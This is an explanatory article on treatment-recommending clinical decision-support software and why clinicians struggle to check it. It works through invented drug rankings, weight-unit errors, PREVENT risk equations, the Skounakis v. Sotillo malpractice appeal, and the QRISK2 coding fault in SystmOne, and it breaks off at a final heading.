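# Clinical decision-support software that recommends treatment from vital signs and age, and why clinicians cannot independently check its calculations

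## How treatment-recommending software works and what checking it involves

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Much of it performs simple tasks, such as warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. Some of it uses the patient's age, weight and vital signs (basic body measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation) to recommend a treatment, or several in order of preference. A clinician accepts or rejects the recommendation and signs the prescription. The clinician usually sees the recommendation and perhaps a line of explanation, but not the calculation behind it.

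*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces clinical decision support (CDS) to the 1970s, when the programs were slow and rarely used outside universities. Electronic health records brought CDS into wider use. By 2017, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of it, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US patient-safety site PSNet. Those figures include the simplest allergy alerts, so they are a poor guide to how many clinicians receive ranked treatments. NHS England describes a more extensive system at Cambridge University Hospitals, where the record system raises an alert when a patient's observations fit the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It then prompts the clinician through the tests and, once the clinician has chosen an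 antibiotic, recommends the dose and how often to give it.

### From the record to the screen

A recommendation starts with an event in the record system, such as a doctor opening a chart or getting ready to sign an order. *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from the health-data standards body HL7, describes how the record system then sends the clinical decision support (CDS) service the patient's identifier and, usually, data the service has asked for in advance. The service computes its advice and returns a "card" to display on the screen. The data travel with the request because the whole exchange should take about half a second.

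The packet can contain little data. In one of the standard's examples, the service requests only the most recent blood-sugar test result on file. That result may be from last week or three years ago, and HL7 lists advice computed from outdated patient data among the safety risks.

Next the software has to turn the data into numbers that its formula can use. It converts units, or assumes them. It also needs a rule for missing values, because many formulas give no answer if one value is absent. QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke, replaces a missing blood pressure or cholesterol value with an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, as Pate, Emsley and colleagues explain in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019). *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction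 model* (2025), which reproduced the defaults of QRISK's newer version, reports that a patient with no smoking record counts as a non-smoker, one with no recorded ethnicity as white, and one with no diabetes entry as free of diabetes. These defaults are sensible guesses for a population, but they lower the calculated risk for a smoker whose doctor never asked about smoking.

Measurements are also not missing at random. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* points out that clinicians measure more often when they expect an abnormal result. The absence of a test is therefore weak evidence of how ill they thought the patient was, and filling the gap with an average discards that evidence.

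Once the program has the numbers, it removes treatments that the patient should not have, then scores and sorts the rest. The results appear on a card, which HL7 requires to carry a short label naming the source of the advice. A web link to that source is optional. The service may also mark one suggestion as recommended, and the record system may highlight or preselect it, so the top-ranked treatment can already be selected when the clinician first sees the card.

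### What each input does

Blood pressure is often what the treatment is meant to change. The current US guideline sets a goal of below 130/80 mm Hg for all adults, with some additional considerations (American College of Cardiology, 2025). Treatment also depends on the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, calculated with an equation called PREVENT. If that risk is under 7.5%, a patient at or above 130/80 first gets three to six months of lifestyle changes, and medication only if the pressure stays high, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025).

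Age works in two places. It raises the output of nearly every risk equation, and it changes how the body handles drugs, mainly because the kidneys clear them more slowly as people grow older. A common way to estimate that clearance is the Cockcroft-Gault formula. For a man it is

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL),

where creatinine is a waste product that doctors measure in the blood. A 68-year-old man of 82 kg with a creatinine of 1.0 comes out at 82 mL/min. Make him 48 and the answer is 105, which for some drugs means a different dose. Age can also move a treatment target. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, recommend an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure in septic shock, but suggest a range of 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older.

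The dose is proportional to weight, at a set number of milligrams, units or millilitres per kilogram. A slow heart rate can rule out a drug, because several heart and blood pressure drugs slow the pulse further. Sources differ on how slow is too slow. *Polypharmacy and Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Initiation Among Adults Hospitalized With Heart Failure* treats a heart rate below 60 beats per minute as a contraindication to beta-blockers, a common family of these drugs. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review, instead advises caution when a slow pulse causes symptoms, and reserves absolute prohibitions for conditions such as serious conduction block. A doctor can decide without an exact cut-off, but a program needs one, and someone has to choose it.

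### An invented ranking

This example is invented and is not for clinical use. The patient is 68 years old, weighs 82 kg and has a blood pressure of 158/92 and a heart rate of 54. The program compares three drug classes. The *7th Brazilian Guideline of Arterial Hypertension* describes a difference between two types of calcium-channel blocker. Those of the amlodipine type widen the blood vessels and have little effect on the heart rate, while those of the diltiazem type can slow the heart. Thiazide diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water.

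The program gives each drug class 10 points for expected benefit, then subtracts penalties. Giving every class the same points is a simplification, but *Pharmacotherapy for Essential Hypertension*, a 2022 review, reports minimal differences in how well blood pressure drugs work.

| Drug class | Benefit | Standing penalties | Penalty for heart rate under 60 | Score at 54 | Score at 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
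| Amlodipine type | 10 | 2 (ankle swelling) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Thiazide diuretic | 10 | 3 (low blood sodium, age over 65) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Diltiazem type | 10 | 1 (drug interactions) | 6 | 3 | 9 |

At a heart rate of 54, the program ranks the amlodipine type first and the diltiazem type last. If the heart rate is 74 and everything else stays the same, it ranks the diltiazem type first. A brisk walk to the clinic could account for much of that difference in heart rate, so the ranking may depend on which reading the program happened to retrieve.

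The ranking depends just as much on the penalties. If the developer had set no penalty for ankle swelling, the amlodipine type would have scored 10 and ranked first at either heart rate. When treatments work about equally well, such small judgements determine the ranking, and a clinician who sees only three drug names in order cannot detect them.

### The same weight in the wrong unit

A wrong input can do more damage than a debatable penalty. For adults with septic shock, or with sepsis that leaves the tissues short of blood, SCCM suggests at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. For the 82 kg patient, that is 30 × 82 = 2,460 mL. If a nurse reads the scale in pounds and types 181 into a field that expects kilograms, the program multiplies 30 by 181 and recommends 5,430 mL, almost three litres more. The same error in the Cockcroft-Gault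 formula would raise a clearance of 82 to 181, making an older patient's kidneys appear to work better than a young athlete's.

Both multiplications are correct. Anyone who repeats them from the number in the weight field will get the same answer and feel reassured.

*Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) describes a similar case in Pennsylvania. A physician entered a 160-pound patient's weight as 160 kg. The pharmacy used that weight to prepare a dose of alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, and the nurses checked the dose against the same wrong weight before starting the infusion. Someone noticed the error about 50 minutes later, after the patient had received about 15.6 mg too much. The patient later bled into the chest and needed a breathing tube.

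The case comes from a set of 1,291 weight-related reports that Pennsylvania facilities filed between December 2008 and November 2015. Of these, 300 involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. Most errors reached the patient, though only 11 caused recorded harm. Incident reports cannot show how often such errors happen, because unnoticed errors go unreported, but they do show how the errors occur. One order for heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, automatically used an estimated admission weight of 63 kg for a woman who weighed 58 kg. In another case, staff corrected a weight from 82 kg to 68 kg, but new weights in the health record did not pass to the pharmacy's system.

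A patient's weight may be recorded correctly, in the correct unit, and still be the wrong weight to use in the calculation. SCCM advises using actual body weight to calculate fluid volume, but adjusted or ideal weight when the body mass index is above 30. If the 82 kg patient were 160 cm tall, the index would be 32. Using an ideal weight of, say, 60 kg would reduce the volume to 1,800 mL.

### Four ways to build the software

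The invented ranking is a set of written rules. This is the oldest method, in which people write medical knowledge as IF-THEN statements and the program applies them. According to PSNet, most existing systems are built this way. Each rule can be read on its own. The main work is updating the rules as guidelines change, and Sutton and colleagues report that even the most advanced institutions struggle to keep up.

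Risk equations such as PREVENT and QRISK are published formulas that use patient data to calculate the probability of an event, for example a heart attack within ten years. The treatment recommendation comes from a separate guideline, which sets the level of risk at which a treatment is offered. In England, when Pate and colleagues wrote, patients with a ten-year risk of 10% or more were eligible for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. An outsider who has the published coefficients and the patient's data can reproduce the risk calculation in a spreadsheet.

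Learned models can have anywhere from a few dozen to many millions of numerical settings, which a fitting procedure adjusts until the model's outputs match what happened to past patients. In the larger models, no single setting corresponds to a medical statement that a doctor could agree or disagree with, which is what people mean when they call such a model a black box.

Language models are also learned models, but they learn from text. Given a description of the patient, a language model generates advice word by word, and it can add reasons in the same fluent prose. Those reasons are also generated text, not a record of the computation, and they may be sound even when they don't describe it. Asking the same question again can also produce different wording or different advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, raises the concern that assured language conveys more confidence than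 the output deserves, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

Real products mix these methods. A learned model may estimate the risk, for instance, while a written rule decides which drug goes with it.

### Three kinds of check

People who demand that a doctor "check" the software may have any of three activities in mind.

Recomputing means repeating the calculation from the same inputs to check the result. In the invented example, this takes a minute with the table and is impossible without it. Recomputing catches faulty arithmetic and faulty code but not a wrong input, as the Pennsylvania nurses found with the 181 in the weight field.

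Reviewing the basis means examining the inputs, logic, data and studies behind a recommendation, but the reviewer need not repeat the calculations. A reviewer would ask where the weight came from, why a slow heart rate counts for 6 points, and whether anyone had tested the program on patients from a different place or period than the patients used to build it (external validation). Reviewing the basis is the check that matters in US law, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when software that allows such review is not regulated as a medical device.

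Judging the recommendation means deciding from one's own medical knowledge whether the treatment suits the patient, which requires no access to the software. At a heart rate of 74, for example, the software correctly calculates a ranking with the diltiazem type on top, but a doctor might well object because the *7th Brazilian Guideline of Arterial Hypertension* limits drugs of that type to specific cases. The doctor might also object that the ranking lists only single drugs. A pressure of 158/92 counts as stage 2 hypertension, for which the American Heart Association prefers to start with two first-line drugs in one pill.

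Clinicians are good at catching absurd errors but much worse at catching errors that leave the advice plausible. According to a Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory article, astute clinicians often spot a mix-up of pounds and kilograms because the number does not fit the patient, but relying on such vigilance is not enough. If a bug swapped the amlodipine-type drug and the thiazide, which are one point apart, most doctors would see two reasonable drugs in a reasonable order.

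### Why clinicians cannot see the calculation

Software is opaque when the user cannot see how the inputs led to the output. Opacity has four common sources, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The simplest obstacle to checking the software is secrecy, because a company that treats its formula as property does not publish it. Complexity is an obstacle even when the formula is published, because a doctor who receives a file with a million fitted numbers can see all of them but still understand very little about how the software reaches its recommendations.

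Hidden data handling gets less attention than secrecy or complexity, but it can produce wrong results even when the formula is public and simple. It includes converting units, replacing missing values with averages, and labeling data with codes for use by another system. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine failures related to how systems coded the route of a medicine (by mouth, into a vein, onto the skin). Some produced false alerts, and some suppressed alerts that should have appeared. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* calls defects in clinical decision support "surprisingly common" and notes that missing alerts can go undetected for long periods. That makes sense, since a clinician has no reason to investigate when no alert appears.

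Lack of time keeps clinicians from checking even software that shows how it reaches its recommendations. A doctor with ten minutes per patient will not rework a formula, and in an emergency will not read the explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise reasons, in the text transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

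Shortage of time also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. The FDA text distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. Heavy workload and complex tasks make both more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points to evidence that highly accurate automation increases the bias, making users less able to catch the remaining failures. Sutton and colleagues add that CDS can give staff the impression that someone or something has already verified the order.

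### Why the patient's outcome rarely settles the matter

For most treatments, clinicians cannot detect bad advice by seeing whether the patients who follow it do badly. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of a heart attack over ten years, and a drug cuts that risk by a quarter. Without the drug, 100 of them would have a heart attack, and the drug reduces that number to 75. The advice to take it was right for the group, yet 75 people had a heart attack after following it. Another 900 would have stayed well anyway. The drug prevented a heart attack in the remaining 25, but nobody can identify them, because no patient can go through the same decade both with and without the drug.

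The risk estimate is just as hard to test on one person. Pate and colleagues rebuilt QRISK2, an earlier version of the British calculator, from the records of 3.8 million patients. They then made further versions with more risk factors, adjustments for region and for the fall in heart disease over time, and better handling of missing values. Among patients whose risk the basic version put between 9% and 10%, just under the threshold for a statin, the fullest version gave 95% of the women risks between 4.4% and 16.3%, and the men's range was similar. Yet by the usual measure, the versions were almost equally good at ranking people by risk. Whether or not one of these patients had a heart attack within ten years, the outcome would be compatible with a true risk of either 4% or 16%.

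Clinicians can sometimes detect an error from a patient's results, mostly when a drug acts fast and a test measures its effect. A member of staff discovered that the woman's heparin order had pulled in the wrong weight because her blood tests showed too strong an effect on two consecutive days. With blood pressure pills, a home monitor shows within weeks whether the pressure has fallen, but not whether another drug would have lowered it further or with fewer side effects. When a patient takes a statin to prevent a heart attack ten years away, the doctor may never see any sign of an error. People find such errors by comparing many patients or inspecting the software.

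## Skounakis v. Sotillo: a death after software-recommended weight-loss drugs

Michelle Skounakis was trying to lose weight under the care of Dr. Melissa Sotillo, an obstetrician and gynecologist. Sotillo used a computer program from Dr. G's Franchising Companies, a Florida business that franchises a weight-loss system to clinics. Michelle had received prescriptions for several drugs, including phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant related to the amphetamines. After almost six months her weight loss had stalled, and Sotillo followed the program in prescribing Cytomel, a brand of the thyroid hormone liothyronine. Michelle died within fifteen days of that prescription.

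These facts come from *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, an opinion that the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey issued on 19 March 2018. Michelle's husband, Emanuel, had sued Sotillo, her practice and Dr. G's for malpractice and negligence. The trial court dismissed the suit before trial, and the appeal judges revived it. The opinion therefore records what the husband's experts alleged, which no jury had yet weighed.

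### How the experts explained the death

The autopsy found that a clot and fatty plaque had completely blocked the start of the left main coronary artery, which supplies blood to much of the heart muscle.

Emanuel's lawyers retained two experts. Christine Stork, a doctor of pharmacy, explained that phendimetrazine narrows the arteries, increases the shearing force of the blood inside them and speeds up the heart. Too much Cytomel can also speed up the heart. Bruce Decter, an internist and cardiologist, said that the two drugs raised Michelle's heart rate, which tore a small plaque in the artery, and that a clot then formed and closed the artery.

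The timing fits this account, since the drug's effect peaks two or three days after treatment starts, according to an older, undated *CYTOMEL* label. But it could also be a coincidence, because Michelle already had plaque in the artery, and plaques can tear in people who take neither drug. Stork was also talking about excess amounts of Cytomel, and the opinion does not give her dose.

### What the drug labels warned

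Cytomel has a black-box warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The current warning, in Pfizer's *CYTOMEL (liothyronine sodium) tablets, for oral use* (2025), is against using thyroid hormones for obesity or weight loss. In people with normal thyroid function, doses within the body's daily needs do not reduce weight. Larger doses can be life-threatening, particularly when taken with sympathomimetic amines, the family of stimulants that includes many appetite suppressants.

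The older label contains much the same warning, along with advice to use great caution when a doctor suspects coronary artery disease. Decter faulted Sotillo for not knowing about the black-box warning.

The label for phendimetrazine is just as hard to reconcile with the prescription. *Phendimetrazine Tartrate Extended-release Capsules*, a version revised in October 2011, classes the drug as a sympathomimetic amine, so the Cytomel warning covers it without naming it. The label limits phendimetrazine to a few weeks' use as the sole drug treatment for obesity and rules it out for patients with an overactive thyroid, a condition that excess Cytomel mimics. According to the label, patients develop tolerance within a few weeks, and the doctor should then stop the drug. If Michelle was still taking phendimetrazine when her weight loss stalled, her doctor should have stopped it under the label,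 but the program's plan added a second drug.

This label may not apply to her case, because the opinion does not specify which form of phendimetrazine she took, how long she took it, or when she died. The docket number shows only that the suit dates from 2012.

### The body mass index of 30

Decter also alleged that Michelle should not have received the weight-loss drugs at all, because her body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) was below 30. That threshold comes from the informed consent form, and it is unclear from the opinion whether the software also applied it.

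A hypothetical woman who is 1.65 m tall and weighs 84 kg has a body mass index of 30.9. If she loses 5 kg, it falls to 29.0, so she meets the threshold at her first visit but not months later, when her doctor considers adding another drug. A program that checks eligibility therefore also needs a rule about when to check. The phendimetrazine label avoids the problem by using the *initial* body mass index, and it lowers the threshold to 27 for patients with another risk factor, such as diabetes.

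Michelle's body mass index may have fallen in this way, or it may never have reached 30. If it never did, the program may have had no eligibility check or may have used the wrong height or weight. The opinion does not give her measurements, so there is no way to tell. Her doctor could have found out by measuring her height and weight and checking the consent form.

### Who may testify about a software recommendation

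A medical malpractice plaintiff usually needs an expert to explain what competent care would have been and how the defendant fell short. Decter gave this opinion about both defendants. He wrote that Sotillo had failed to take a full history and examine Michelle fully, had given her drugs for which she did not qualify, and had combined Cytomel with phendimetrazine. He faulted Dr. G's for including that combination in its program even though the dangers were well known.

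After three years of discovery, the defendants persuaded the trial court to exclude Decter's opinions. The judge considered him unqualified to assess Sotillo's work as a general practitioner, and unqualified to assess the program because he was not a software expert. The judge also called his conclusions "net opinions," New Jersey's term for expert conclusions without supporting facts or reasoning, and refused Emanuel's request for time to find another expert. A different judge then dismissed the whole suit because no expert supported it.

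The first judge had said that Decter "cannot possibly opine about the efficacy of the software." Although a cardiologist cannot find a bug in a program, this view would have made secrecy a good legal defense. A family that wanted to sue over a program's advice would first have needed an expert who could examine the program, and the less the company disclosed, the harder that examination would have been.

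The Appellate Division rejected all three grounds. Decter criticized the program for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs, and he could do that without explaining how the software worked. His clinical experience qualified him to say whether the drugs were appropriate.

Decter's qualifications to judge Sotillo took longer to settle, because New Jersey law requires the expert's background to match the defendant's. Sotillo specialized in obstetrics and gynecology, but the parties agreed that she was acting as a general practitioner when she treated weight, since weight-loss management is not a recognized specialty. The judges found Decter qualified because he had spent most of the preceding year treating patients, which included weighing the risks and benefits of medications. He had prescribed Cytomel only for thyroid disease, had never prescribed Michelle's other drugs, and relied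 on Stork for the pharmacology. The judges considered these gaps relevant to his credibility, but not a reason to bar his testimony.

The judges also found that Decter had given reasons for his conclusions, because he had explained each step from the drugs to the blocked artery. They dealt with Dr. G's in one sentence, reasoning that Sotillo's prescriptions followed the program, so Decter could also assert that the company's negligence caused the death. That link is thin because Sotillo might have prescribed Cytomel without the program, a possibility the opinion does not discuss.

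Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, a commentary from the law firm Holland & Knight, finds it straightforward that a physician is the right expert on whether drugs suit a patient, regardless of whether a colleague, a program or a textbook suggested them. The ruling fits complaints about the treatment itself. If a family instead alleged that a program had retrieved another patient's weight, a cardiologist could say that the resulting dose was wrong, but someone else would have to explain how the program produced it.

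### What Sotillo could have checked

The judges reasoned that Decter, a cardiologist, could judge the drugs without knowing the program's code, and the same reasoning applies to Sotillo, the doctor who prescribed them. The opinion gives no indication that she could have recomputed the recommendation. To review its basis, she would have needed to know why the program added a thyroid hormone, and the opinion does not record what Dr. G's had told her. But she could have judged the recommendation by reading the Cytomel label, whose most prominent warning is against this use.

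The software's opacity therefore does little to explain this prescription. Automation bias might explain it, but the opinion contains no evidence of how Sotillo reached her decision. She was working outside her specialty, and unfamiliarity with the drug would also explain it. When a program lets doctors offer treatments they do not normally provide, they are likely to use it where their own judgment is weakest, even though that judgment may be the only check on the program.

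Hatfield's *Professionally Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with this case and asks whether professionals use software to extend their expertise or replace it. If Decter was right that Sotillo did not know about the warning, the program had replaced expertise she needed.

Cytomel's printed warning applied to every patient taking the drug only to lose weight, so this error was much easier to recognize than substituting one reasonable blood pressure drug for another.

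### What the opinion leaves out

The judges do not explain in the opinion how the program produced its recommendation. It may have calculated something from Michelle's heart rate, weight and age, or followed a fixed plan that added Cytomel for every patient whose weight loss stalled. The judges do not list the inputs, describe what Sotillo saw on the screen, or mention whether the program displayed any warning.

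*Dr. G's Weight Loss & Wellness Sells First Franchise Under The Physician's Model* (2014), a press release from Dr. G's, says that the company's "proprietary software" and a full medical evaluation produce customized plans. The evaluation covers blood tests, an electrocardiogram, metabolic rate, body composition, behavioral history and "lifestyle aspirations." An electrocardiogram shows the heart rate, which both of Michelle's drugs can raise, but the release does not say whether the software used it to choose or exclude drugs. The release is weak evidence of what the program did for Michelle, because it was meant to sell franchises and appeared about two years after the suit began.

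No court filing that lists the program's inputs appears to be available online. There also appears to be no online record of what happened after the appeal judges sent the case back for trial, such as a verdict, settlement or dismissal. Hatfield wrote in 2019 that the New Jersey courts were still deciding who was at fault.

The opinion is also unpublished, which means that anyone can read it, but it binds only the parties and is not precedent. Another New Jersey judge could therefore exclude another cardiologist's testimony because the cardiologist is not a software expert. The opinion did not find anyone at fault. Hatfield's introduction states that the prescription killed the patient, but the appeal judges held only that Decter could say so at trial.

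### Three questions the appeal left open

Two weeks after the decision, Weiss identified three questions that the judges had not addressed. Courts have since heard other claims over medical software, such as *Sampson v. HeartWise* in Alabama, but those questions remain largely open. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* still finds little case law on the duties of AI developers or on what counts as causing harm.

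Weiss first asks whether a program can have a "standard of care". The law judges doctors by what a competent doctor would have done, but it judges products under product liability, by whether they were defective. If a program is a product, a court has to decide how accurate it should be, and Weiss doubts that practicing physicians are the right experts on that. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that software regulated by the FDA seems to have the status of a medical product. Their argument would not settle the matter for Dr. G's program, because the court did not say in its opinion whether the FDA regulated it.

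Weiss next considers causation. The program apparently gave its advice to Sotillo, and Michelle could not have obtained either drug without a prescription. Weiss expects courts to hold that a doctor cannot delegate medical judgment to a program. Dr. G's could then argue that Sotillo's decision, not its software, caused the harm. But the company built the program for doctors to follow, so a doctor following it was the most foreseeable result.

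The last question involves the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, because the doctor knows both the drug and the patient and decides whether to prescribe. New Jersey's highest court stated the rule in *Niemiera v. Schneider*, a 1989 vaccine case quoted in FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*. Weiss thinks the doctrine would have applied if Emanuel had sued the maker of Cytomel for failing to warn his wife, because the warning was on the label.

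It is less clear that a software company could use the same defense. Weiss imagines that Dr. G's had told doctors to consult the prescribing information for every drug the program recommended. Sotillo could then have found the warning, and the company could say that it had done what a drug maker does. But the program recommended Cytomel for weight loss, a use the drug's maker had warned doctors against. A general instruction to read the label would not have alerted Sotillo to this conflict.

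New Jersey also recognizes an exception. In *Perez v. Wyeth*, a 1999 case about a contraceptive implant, its highest court held that drug companies that advertise directly to consumers must warn them too (Matteo, Leardi and Liebman, *Perez v. Wyeth and Direct-to-Consumer Ads*, 2005). Dr. G's promoted its program to the public under its own name, so a patient's lawyer could argue that the company had to warn patients itself. A court would first have to extend the doctrine and its exception from drugs to software.

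## QRISK2 in SystmOne: a published formula calculated from wrong data

QRISK2, the British heart-risk calculator, was far more open than Dr. G's proprietary program. Its formula was public, and anyone could run it on a free website. But the copy inside SystmOne, a record system used in about 2,600 British general practices, gave some patients wrong scores between 2009 and 2016 because wrong data were entered into a sound formula.

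Working through a risk equation for one patient shows why such a fault is hard to notice. The American PREVENT equations suit this because their coefficients are public and the 2025 US blood pressure guideline uses their result in a treatment decision.

### One patient through the PREVENT equations

A risk equation multiplies each item of patient data by a weight, called a coefficient, then adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, publishes the PREVENT coefficients, with separate sets for women and men and for each outcome. The blood pressure guideline uses the equation for total cardiovascular disease, which covers heart attack, stroke and heart failure.

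A hypothetical 55-year-old man has a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 135 mm Hg. His total cholesterol is 5.2 mmol/L, of which 1.3 is HDL, the "good" kind. His eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, is 90. He does not smoke, does not have diabetes, and does not take blood pressure drugs or a statin.

The equation measures most values as a distance from a reference point. Age enters as (age − 55) ÷ 10, so at 55 it adds nothing. His HDL and eGFR also sit at their reference points. A systolic pressure above 110 enters as (pressure − 130) ÷ 20, which for him is 0.25, and its coefficient is 0.336. The rest of his cholesterol enters as 5.2 − 1.3 − 3.5 = 0.4, with a coefficient of 0.0736. The constant for men is −3.031, so the sum is

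x = −3.031 + (0.336 × 0.25) + (0.0736 × 0.4) = −2.918.

The risk is eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ), where x is the sum and e is about 2.718. This keeps the risk between 0 and 100% whatever the sum is. Here eˣ is 0.054, so the ten-year risk is 0.054 ÷ 1.054, or 5.1%.

The table repeats the calculation with ten more years of age, and then with 20 mm Hg more pressure.

| Term | Age 55, pressure 135 | Age 65, pressure 135 | Age 55, pressure 155 |
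|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.031 | −3.031 | −3.031 |
| Age | 0 | 0.769 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.420 |
| Cholesterol | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Age combined with pressure and cholesterol | 0 | −0.047 | 0 |
| Sum (x) | −2.92 | −2.20 | −2.58 |
| Ten-year risk | 5.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

Being ten years older nearly doubles the risk, while an extra 20 mm Hg of blood pressure raises it by less than half. The small negative term at 65 reflects the slightly lower weight the equation gives to high blood pressure and cholesterol in older people.

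The guideline then compares the percentage with its 7.5% threshold to decide on treatment. The man with a pressure of 135 is below the threshold at 55 and tries lifestyle changes first, but at 65, with the same pressure, he gets a drug. According to the American Heart Association, patients qualify for a drug whatever their PREVENT risk if their pressure averages 140/90 or more, or if it is 130/80 or more and they have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease.

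At 55 with a blood pressure of 155, he also gets a drug, but only because of his blood pressure. The equation puts his risk at 7.0%, which is still under the threshold. A doctor who saw only "start medication" on the screen could not tell which rule had produced the advice.

The 7.5% threshold is a choice, like the penalties in the invented drug ranking. The guideline set it partly to match the patients in trials such as SPRINT and partly to match the thresholds of older equations, according to an American Heart Association summary. The guideline also advises doctors to weigh individual circumstances and patients' preferences, especially near the threshold. The invented man has a risk of 7.2% at 60 and 7.7% at 61, so turning 61 moves him from lifestyle changes to a drug. The equation helps decide whether he gets a drug, and other software helps choose which one.

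Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated the ages at which other people would reach a risk of 7.5%. With average risk factors, a man reaches it at 63 and a woman at 68. A man with diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function (stage 3 chronic kidney disease) reaches it at 36. They did the study because the equation has 19 coefficients and its results "may not be intuitive" to doctors or patients. For example, body weight affects PREVENT's separate heart failure equation but not the one for total cardiovascular disease, so the man whose risk is 5.1% could gain 20 kg without changing that figure if his other values stayed the same. QRISK, by contrast, takes height and weight as inputs.

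### Two ways for a risk score to be wrong

A model can predict badly even when the software calculates it correctly, which is called model error. Critics say the Pooled Cohort Equations, PREVENT's American predecessor, overestimate risk in today's population. According to MDCalc, PREVENT's estimates for the same patient are generally 40% to 50% lower.

Researchers look for model error by comparing predictions with what happened to patients. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports such a test on 3.3 million people whose data were not used to build the equations. The typical C-statistic was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. For women, this means that given one who developed cardiovascular disease and one who did not, the equation assigned the higher risk to the one who developed it roughly 79% of the time.

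An implementation error is a fault in one copy of a model. The published formula may be sound, but a programmer can mistype a coefficient, or the software can pass the formula the wrong data. A test on 3.3 million people will not detect such an error, because the researchers run their own copy on their own data.

A program could easily make such an error with PREVENT. The American cholesterol guideline uses another PREVENT equation, which leaves out heart failure. For the invented man at 65, that equation gives 6.4% instead of 10.0%. A program that compared 6.4% with the blood pressure threshold of 7.5% would advise waiting before starting a drug, even though every coefficient was correct.

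MDCalc's page may contain a small copying error. In the heart failure formula, the term for a body mass index above 30 appears twice, the second time among terms that otherwise all include age, so it is probably missing its age factor. The coefficient is so small that the result hardly changes, and the error may be only in the printed formula. But it shows that a published formula can still be copied incorrectly.

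### How SystmOne misread its own records

General practices store diagnoses and habits as codes. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2, while SystmOne stored its records in a related set called CTV3. TPP, which makes SystmOne, therefore needed a translation table so the calculator could recognize, for example, that a patient smoked.

This table was faulty. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were already missing from the tool before TPP built it into SystmOne, and that errors in translating Read 2 to CTV3 made the problem worse. The claim about missing codes puts some of the blame on ClinRisk, the company that developed QRISK2.

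TPP does not seem to have published which codes failed, but the PREVENT example shows how one bad code can change a risk score. Suppose the 55-year-old man smokes. Smoking adds 0.439 to his sum, which brings his risk to 7.7% and entitles him to a drug straight away. If the translation table lacks the code his practice uses for smokers, the software treats him as a non-smoker, calculates 5.1% and advises lifestyle changes. An error can also raise the score. If he did not smoke, but the table translated the code for his father's diabetes as a diagnosis of his own, his risk would rise from 5.1% to 10.4%.

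The MHRA (2016), Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that SystmOne may have overestimated some patients' risk and underestimated others'.

### How the fault came to light

TPP identified the mapping errors in April 2016, according to Geddes in *In full*, the text of a letter to practices from NHS England's head of primary care commissioning. It is less clear what prompted TPP to look. General practitioner (GP) leaders said that pop-up messages in SystmOne had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months, the doctors' magazine Pulse reported in May. TPP told practices about the size of the problem on 29 April and sent them lists of patients to review. But it left the calculator running until the MHRA directed it to switch it off, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*.

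The same article reported that the MHRA would look into why the tool had stayed active for so long after the first signs of trouble. The MHRA did not explain this in its closing statement on 9 June. It confirmed the mapping errors and the repair, described the risk to affected patients as a whole as low, and advised patients to keep taking their medicines.

TPP apologized to practices for the inconvenience. It built new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the NHS's information centre, and had the calculator validated externally before practices used it again, Pulse reported. It also wrote reports to identify the patients who most needed review, and agreed to a month-long examination of its systems that would consider compensation for practices.

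TPP repeatedly called QRISK2 an "advisory" tool in its public statements, which was true because doctors could always overrule the score. But national guidance had told GPs to use only QRISK2 to assess patients up to the age of 84. "It's the tool we've been told to use," William Beeby of the GPs' committee told Pulse when the story broke. GPs could hardly be expected to doubt a calculator that the guidance required them to use.

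### How many patients, and what happened to their treatment

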